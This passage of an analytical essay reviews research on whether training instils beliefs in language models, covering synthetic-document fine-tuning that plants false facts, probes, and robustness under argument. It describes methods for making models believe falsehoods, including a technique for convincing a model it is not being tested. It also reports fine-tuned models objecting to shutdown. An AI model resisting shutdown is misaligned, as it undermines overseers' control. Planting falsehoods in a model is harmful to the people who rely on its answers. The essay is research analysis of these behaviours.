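One reader commenting on *Consciousness Cluster* argued that the preferences were obvious consequences of the claim to be conscious. People widely hold that conscious beings deserve moral consideration, and someone who deserves it can expect a right to life, privacy and autonomy. The step to moral consideration does look like an inference from the trained claim and a common premise. But sadness about shutdown doesn't follow, because a conscious being might not mind being shut down. Conscious machines in fiction very often do mind, so a model that had learned to play one would also be sad about shutdown.

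Role-play would be enough to produce this pattern. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.1, without fine-tuning it, to act as if it were conscious, its preferences generally moved in the same directions, and much further. They leave this explanation open. One could test it by adding a premise, such as that shutdown only pauses a model and that it always resumes with its memories intact. This should weaken the fine-tuned model's objection to shutdown if the objection rests on a belief that it would cease to exist, but should make less difference if the model is imitating a stock character.

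### Whether the bird-name model holds that it is the nineteenth century

The training data in the bird-name case are consistent with more than one conclusion. We would expect old names from someone alive in 1870, but also from a modern actor playing a Victorian naturalist, or from an assistant whose users want historical names. This is Goodman's problem again, applied to people and periods instead of numbers.

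Asking the model what year it is doesn't help much, because all three readings predict a nineteenth-century answer. Other questions would separate them better:

| Question | View of the world | Character | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| What year is it? | A nineteenth-century year | A nineteenth-century year | Often a nineteenth-century year |
| How old is someone born in 1850? | An age that fits that year | An age that fits that year | No reason for the age to fit |
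| Leaving aside any role, what is the date really? | The same year | A modern year | Depends on the wording |

If a model has adopted the worldview of an earlier period, that should also affect tasks in which nobody mentions the period, such as dating an invoice. If a user shows it a newspaper from 2020, it should express confusion or call the paper a possible forgery, whereas a model that is only playing a role could identify the paper immediately.

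Ye and colleagues collected the less informative kind of answer. Their prompts included the question about the year, and a judge model scored how clearly each reply read as if its writer lived in the nineteenth century. These scores measure how far the behaviour spreads, but we can't use them to decide which reading is right. Besides the bird names, they found many other small datasets with the same effect on a model with 1.7 billion weights, and 85% of these also raised the behaviour in all five other models they tried. However, some of their datasets lost their side effects when the researchers trained on them again, and they note that Betley, Cocola and colleagues had seen similar instability. If the outcome can change between training runs, the data probably allow more than one solution.

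Sturgeon and colleagues came closest to testing the distinction between a view and a character, though they used historical characters rather than models trained on bird names. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and looked at false statements that people of the time believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. They trained a linear probe on the model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, and scaled its output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also had the model assert each false statement, then either challenged it or asked a question whose answer depended on the statement.

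| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Simple training on in-character answers barely changed the probe's readings. The model often withdrew a false statement while still speaking as the character, so a low rate of defending such statements doesn't mean it had stopped playing the character. A model can therefore behave very much like a character without adopting the character's view of the world. The gap narrowed with more intensive training, which used a written description of the character's outlook and had the model describe itself as that character.

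The bird-name model may not be only acting. Sturgeon and colleagues told their character models whom to play at test time, but nobody gives the bird-name model a role. In that respect it resembles the model trained on bad medical advice, which showed the largest shift. Still, "writes as a text of that time would" is the safer description for now, because it is enough to explain all the answers collected so far.

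The medical-advice model's shift of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, though nothing about bad medical advice implies that an atrocity never happened. If the probe tracks what the model treats as true, training changed that on a logically unrelated subject. But the probe may instead track how likely or coherent a statement seems, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that has moved towards villainous text would assign such statements a higher probability.

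### Spread by association and spread by implication

Training a model on a claim may change its other answers because the model is implicitly committed to the claim's consequences, or because it associates the claim with whatever tends to accompany it in text. The two often produce the same answers, because people write about the consequences of what they believe. A wide spread of changed answers is therefore weak evidence of commitment unless implication and association predict different answers to some of the test questions. A model moved by association will adopt opinions that don't follow from the claim, such as a political opinion from support for a football team, and miss consequences that nobody has written about, such as a particular person's age in 1870.

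Human beliefs also come in clusters that logic doesn't explain, and we don't usually deny that people hold those beliefs. Someone who thinks she is incapable may give up easily and remember her failures better than her successes, although neither follows strictly from the belief. If a theory of human belief can predict which of a model's answers will change and which won't, that is some evidence that the model's cluster is more than loose association.

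Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested this with Beck's theory, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. The theory traces many of a person's reactions to core beliefs about the self. The researchers trained ten open models on about 340 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone who held one of six beliefs: that they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. They reasoned that if a model learned only associations with the wording, its other answers would change in no particular direction. If it learned a negative tone, all three negative beliefs would increase together, and if it learned a belief, mainly that belief would increase.

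A questionnaire written by clinicians offered one reply for each belief. On kinds of question absent from training, such as how the speaker copes or explains events, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training. When they chose among the three beliefs with the same tone, they picked the trained one about half the time, compared with the third expected from a general change of tone. The exception was training on "unlovable", which increased choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".

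The belief also changed behaviour. Models trained on "incapable" and models trained on "capable" got about the same number of factual questions right when they had to answer. When allowed to say "I don't know", the "incapable" models did so about three to six times as often on questions that both kinds of model had answered correctly. The researchers had predicted this, and the training data contained no factual questions.

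This is the best reply to the objection that the models learned only associations, and it rules out several simple versions of that objection. But Wu and colleagues define association narrowly. Pretraining text probably links feeling incapable with giving up and saying "I don't know", so a broader account of association would also predict which way the replies shift. Controlling for similarity between the test replies and the training text doesn't remove such links. Two of their other findings also suggest association. The models' judgements about Jordan, a person who never appeared in training, shifted about as much as their judgements about themselves, though "I am incapable" implies nothing about Jordan. And when the researchers subtracted each reply's score after a neutral prompt, the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief.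 Most of the questionnaire effect in that model was therefore a readiness to produce such sentences in any situation.

The abstentions are harder to dismiss, and a further experiment could show why the models abstain. If a model declines to answer because it treats itself as incapable, showing it a record of its own correct answers should either make it more willing to answer or lead it to explain the record away. Wu and colleagues did not test how their models respond to contrary evidence.

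## How firmly models hold facts put in by training

A model committed to a fact should keep relying on it when someone disputes it, unless the challenge gives a good reason to stop. Wu and colleagues' models changed what they said and did across several tasks, but those changes might not have lasted if someone had argued with the models. Researchers can test how firmly a model holds a fact by implanting a false one, because they then know where the model got it and can use the truth to argue against it.

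### Implanting a false fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning implants a claim by training a model on many generated documents written as if the claim were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

For each fact, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, including background, supporting reasons and likely consequences. A language model then planned, wrote and revised documents set in that world, such as textbooks and news articles. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages, because a model trained only on the synthetic documents tended to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. They then trained a LoRA adapter on the mixture.

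They compared this method with prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, they had a model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions asserting the fact and used the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that a phrase such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking is" leads to a different answer.

They then measured belief depth, which has three parts. Generality is how far the model uses the fact in related tasks, robustness is whether it keeps to the fact under scrutiny and challenge, and the third part is whether it represents the fact internally as it represents things it knows. The 24 facts came in four grades of plausibility:

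| Grade | Example of a false fact | What pretraining had taught the model |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | What really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it |
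| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science that flatly contradicts it |

We can learn little about training from the results for the most recent events, because the original model often already favoured the false versions. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so denials of them sounded plausible. Across all 24 facts, the probability the original model gave the false answer was a good predictor of how well the implanting worked (r² of nearly 0.6 on most measures).

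### From a cake to a bakery's budget

One of the false facts was that cakes should bake at 450 °F (about 230 °C) instead of 350 °F (about 175 °C). If someone asks for the right temperature, a model can answer "450" because it has learned to link that number with cakes. The generality tests require more than that:

- **Oven code.** The model has to write a program for a smart oven, so it must choose a temperature and put it in the right place.
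- **Kitchen safety.** Asked about temperature-related safety rules in a commercial bakery, the model should recommend precautions that suit hotter ovens.
- **Maintenance budget.** To estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, the model has to consider how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

Another language model classified each response by whether it fitted the false fact or the true one better, and the researchers discarded unclear cases. Both the fine-tuned and the prompted models usually relied on the false facts, though less often for egregious ones in practical tasks such as writing code. AlphaEdit did poorly, often changing one consequence of a fact without changing the others.

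A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the original description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but much worse on the generality tests. We would expect this gap between a model that can restate a claim and one that can use it. Although all the synthetic documents were in English, fine-tuned models gave the false answers as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, so they had learned more than a set of English phrases.

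However, these tests don't prove that the model worked out the consequences for itself. The descriptions included some of these consequences, and among 40,000 documents about baking at 450 °F, a few may have mentioned that ovens wear out faster. Searching the documents for each tested consequence would show which answers the model could have repeated from them.

A published example suggests that a judge could also pass a model that simply recites its training text whenever a related topic comes up. One false fact was that financial traders are unconsciously drawn to prices that match Fibonacci ratios. The researchers asked the fine-tuned model to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes combining psychology and finance. Its answer repeated a detail from the description of this false fact, in which an invented hedge fund improved its predictions by 23%. But the calculation multiplied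 programmes, students and fees, and did not use the 23%. A judge could still reasonably say that the answer fitted the false fact. The oven code is better evidence because the program uses the temperature.

### Argument, scrutiny and longer reasoning

Prompting did nearly as well as fine-tuning on generality but much worse on robustness. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In others, they asked the models to find the error in a text that asserted the false fact, or had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argue against it over four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while the fine-tuned models mostly kept to it unless it was egregious.

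For example, in August 2022 Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed protections for abortion rights. The researchers implanted the claim that it had passed by 52% to 48%. When warned about false training, the fine-tuned model still said the amendment had passed, while the prompted model correctly said it had failed.

The published debate about Kansas is a weaker test than it sounds. Claude mainly argued that such a narrow majority was unlikely to change the law so quickly, which is a poor argument because a narrow majority can be enough. The fine-tuned model replied with details from its training documents, such as high turnout in rural counties, which it could have done without holding the claim very firmly.

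Better evidence had more effect. The fine-tuned models relied on the false facts much less when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But search results that supported the falsehood swayed the original model just as easily, so the models seem to defer to search results whether or not the results are correct. A change of mind doesn't always mean that a model lacked commitment to a fact, since a person who believes something should also reconsider when a reliable source contradicts it. Ideally, a model would resist mere insistence but respond to good evidence, and these models can't reliably tell good evidence from bad.

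The researchers also tested whether the fine-tuned models were only pretending to believe the false facts. They told the original model to pretend that a false fact was true, then put it in situations where acting on the falsehood would cause real harm. It often dropped the pretence. For subtle falsehoods and for events before the end of the training data, the fine-tuned models kept to the false fact much more often than the original model did. This is good evidence that they were not playing a role, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues' historical characters often seemed to be.

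Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing, and encouraged it to think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens, after which it began to repeat itself. In the cake example, it acknowledged that people commonly recommend 350 °F but still settled on 450 °F. It switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth if the implanted fact was egregious and towards the falsehood if it was more plausible.

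One explanation is that reasoning training doesn't teach models to check claims they already treat as true. Another is that reasoning for longer gives a model no new evidence about cakes. A person who had read thousands of recipes recommending 450 °F would also have trouble discovering the mistake without baking a cake.

### Using a law and calling it false

Reasoning should help more with gravity, because so much else depends on gravity. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the force between them to a quarter. Under an inverse-cube law, the force would fall to an eighth, and planets would have no stable orbits. A slight disturbance would send a planet spiralling into its sun or away from it. Anyone who accepted the false law and worked out its consequences would have to explain why the Earth has stayed in orbit.

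The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on this law used it to solve physics problems. The law even affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

The request implied that the text contained an error, but that doesn't fully explain the answer. When the researchers made the same kind of request about Kansas, the fine-tuned model raised a confused objection to another detail and repeated that the amendment had passed.

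Probably the gravity model contained both laws, and the type of question determined which one it used. A physics problem may have activated the recent training, while a request to find errors may have activated what the model had learned from textbooks. People can be inconsistent in a similar way. A woman who sets her watch five minutes fast may hurry when she looks at it, even though she would say it is fast if asked. We wouldn't say she believes the time on the watch, although it affects what she does.

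By the definition of implicit commitment, the gravity model is at best partly committed to the false law. It acts on some of the law's consequences, but the state behind those actions doesn't affect its judgement of whether the law is true. In this respect the state resembles the stored rule of grammar in Stich's example. The generality tests alone would not have shown that the state has no effect on that judgement.

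### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues tested how models internally represent implanted facts by training linear probes to tell true statements of general knowledge from false ones, then applying the probes to the implanted facts. A fact passed if the probe classified the implanted false claim as true and the real fact as false. Most facts passed, apart from the egregious ones, whether the researchers had implanted them by fine-tuning or by prompting.

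Prompting succeeded on this probe even though the prompted models often gave up their claims under pressure, so the probe can't be measuring how firmly a model holds a claim. It may be measuring what the model treats as true in its current context.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction in the activations that separated the implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the test also included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, a probe could not succeed just by recognising material from synthetic documents.

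The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but they failed on all the events dated after the training data ended and on three of the five dated before. Some subtle falsehoods that the larger model had defended in argument are therefore probably still represented differently from a model's knowledge.

That difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the implanted facts. The researchers found that one of the probes relied partly on features associated with how normal or surprising something was. The synthetic documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected how the documents presented the facts. The probe also relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which could mean that the model treats some implanted facts more like suppositions.

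### Documents marked as false

People don't normally believe a document that carries a warning that it is false. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every synthetic document, saying that someone had inserted the document into training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false claims. The warnings weakened the models' belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on their belief in the others. Yet when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily noticed the warnings and recognised that the documents were false.

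*Negation Neglect* (2026) also concerns models that fail to learn negations in their training text. This failure seems to support the word-association reading. If training only strengthens links between words that occur together, a document that opens with a warning and then repeatedly recommends 450 °F will link cakes with 450 °F as strongly as a document without the warning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest this explanation for a similar result in their experiments, where models partly adopted definitions that conflicted with the questions and answers in the training data.

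But the training objective could also explain the failure. The document asserts the claim after the warning, and learning the claim helps the model predict that text, whether or not the claim is true. The model could instead learn that the claim appears only in documents with warnings, but that pattern is more complicated, and nothing in the training data rewards learning it. Adding documents that recommend 350 °F and have no warning would reward the model for learning the difference.

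Another experiment is hard to explain by simple association. Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations whose instructions set out the false account, said it was false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once the researchers removed the instructions, the models no longer asserted the false facts, although the training conversations had paired the same words. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the models play a role but not their ordinary answers. A simpler explanation may be that the instructions contained the whole false account, so a model could use them to produce the right replies and had little need to store the facts in its weights.

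Even if models pick up claims by association, they may use them in more sophisticated ways. A child can come to believe something by hearing it often enough, and then reason from it well. The failure to learn from warnings is therefore better evidence about how a model acquires a commitment than about whether it has one. It does count against the idea that a model reads its training documents as a person would, weighing what each one says before accepting it.

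### Whether models weigh their sources

Two studies from 2023 suggest that a source's reliability affects what models learn from it, even if models ignore explicit warnings. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models took up new definitions more readily when the definitions carried the tag that had marked accurate ones earlier. In their second experiment, Berglund and colleagues also found that models favoured reliable sources.

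The design of the definitions experiment makes this result more convincing. The random tags had no meaning from pretraining, and in the second stage of training the model saw only new definitions, with no questions to show which were accurate. The earlier training must therefore have changed how the model learned from later text. The effect grew when the tags were more consistently linked to accuracy, and in the Pythia models it first became noticeable at about one billion weights.

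The effect was small, though, and one result doesn't fit the idea that models learn to trust a source. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this. When they trained on all the data together instead of in two stages, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag.

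Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent credibility of their synthetic documents made little difference to whether models accepted the false facts in them. Models accepted the facts about equally whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

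The findings are compatible because only the definitions experiment gave the models a reason to attend to the source. There, the tag helped the model predict the answers to other questions. In the synthetic documents, every source agreed, so a model gained nothing by distinguishing between them. A famous name may also have had little further effect when 40,000 documents repeated the claim. A fairer comparison would have a university and an unreliable website make conflicting claims equally often, then test which claim the model accepted. So far, the evidence suggests that models can learn to favour a source with a good record in their training data, but not that they generally judge claims by their source's reputation.

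### Training a model to accept what its prompt states

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a separate training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. By "believe", they mean only that the model behaves as if the fact were true. Safety researchers could use this to convince a model that it isn't being tested, for example.

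The researchers generated about 10,000 false facts and wrote a few hundred documents about each. They trained Qwen3-8B on these documents, always with the relevant fact in the marked part of the prompt, and tested it on new facts. A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. When the original model went along with a false fact, it nearly always said where the fact came from, so part of the increase reflects a change in how models talked about the fact.

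When answering questions about a fact's consequences or making rough estimates, the model used most kinds of fact nearly as often as models fine-tuned on each fact separately. But it backed down more often than those models when a user asked whether it was sure and then claimed that authoritative sources disagreed.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This improved its scores, but they warn that the scores are harder to trust because the training rewarded nearly the same behavior that the scores measure. A model could learn to hide the source of a claim without holding the claim any more firmly.

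They therefore looked inside the model, using a method that translates activations from partway through the network into words. When the original model processed a false fact from the prompt, words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared more often than usual. These words hardly appeared in the newly trained model. This is evidence that the trained model wasn't internally rejecting the fact, but it doesn't establish that the model accepted it.

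This isn't out-of-context reasoning, because the fact is in the prompt. The training taught the model to treat whatever appears in a certain place as true, as a general rule. Ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning might also make models more credulous in general. Sutradhar and Roger did find that separately trained models became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. But these models still showed internal signs of rejecting false facts they had not been trained on, so general credulity can't be the whole explanation.

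### Standards for belief

The three measures of belief depth overlap with an earlier philosophical proposal. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four standards that an internal representation should meet, to a reasonable degree, before we call it belief-like. The table compares them with the evidence on implanted facts:

| Standard | What it requires | Evidence from Slocum and colleagues |
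|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer | The probes also worked on other sets of simple true and false statements |
| Coherence | It stays consistent across rewordings, negations and combinations of claims | The gravity model's answers conflicted with one another |
| Uniformity | It works the same way across subjects | Probes trained on general knowledge also classified most implanted falsehoods as true |
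| Use | The model relies on it to produce its answers | Behaviour usually fitted the probe readings, but the probes only read the activations |

Herrmann and Levinstein intend the accuracy standard for finding the representation, so it can be useful even when the facts are deliberately false. Once we know how a model represents things it gets right, we can look for the same representation in its mistakes.

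They also explain why high accuracy is not enough to show that a probe detects truth. In earlier work, they tested published probes that had been right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60%. The probes had been detecting something that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

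Probe results are especially hard to interpret for implanted facts, because a probe might respond to claims that appear often in training text instead of claims the model treats as true. Most true statements of general knowledge appear often, and 40,000 documents make a false one common too, so a probe that tracks frequency would give the same reading as one that tracks what the model treats as true.

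Testing whether a model uses its representation of a claim could help separate these possibilities. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine changing a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, then checking whether the model recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella on a rainy day. In the cake example, researchers could make the same change to the claim about 450 °F and see whether the model writes a lower temperature into its oven code. If it does, the representation helps produce the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

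None of the four standards requires a belief to survive argument. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over time, though they suggest that some stability within a conversation may be reasonable. Robustness is therefore an additional requirement. It is sensible for commitment because a state that disappears at the first objection can't guide much of what a model does.

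### Facts that no document stated

The implanted facts were all stated outright, usually in thousands of documents. Neither Slocum and colleagues nor Sutradhar and Roger tested a fact the model had to infer, such as the identity of City 50337, so their results don't show how firmly a model holds such a fact.

Sturgeon and colleagues' model trained on bad medical advice comes closer, because it often defended false claims about history that were not in its training data. But the data didn't imply those claims either, so the model had not inferred them from evidence.

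A fact that a model inferred might be easier to dislodge than one stated in its training documents. The synthetic documents gave the Kansas model reasons and details to use in an argument, whereas a model trained only on distances has seen no arguments that City 50337 is Paris. But anyone who insists the city is Madrid contradicts thousands of distances that the model has learned. If the model can still use those distances, it has better grounds for resisting than a model trained only on the conclusion.

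Researchers could train one model on distances between City 50337 and other cities, train another on documents stating that City 50337 is Paris, and check that both identify the city equally often. They could then argue to each model that the city is Madrid and ask about its food, its language and its distance from Tokyo. If a model started calling the city Madrid but still described French food and gave the distance from Tokyo to Paris, the argument would have changed the name it gave the city but not the internal state behind its other answers.
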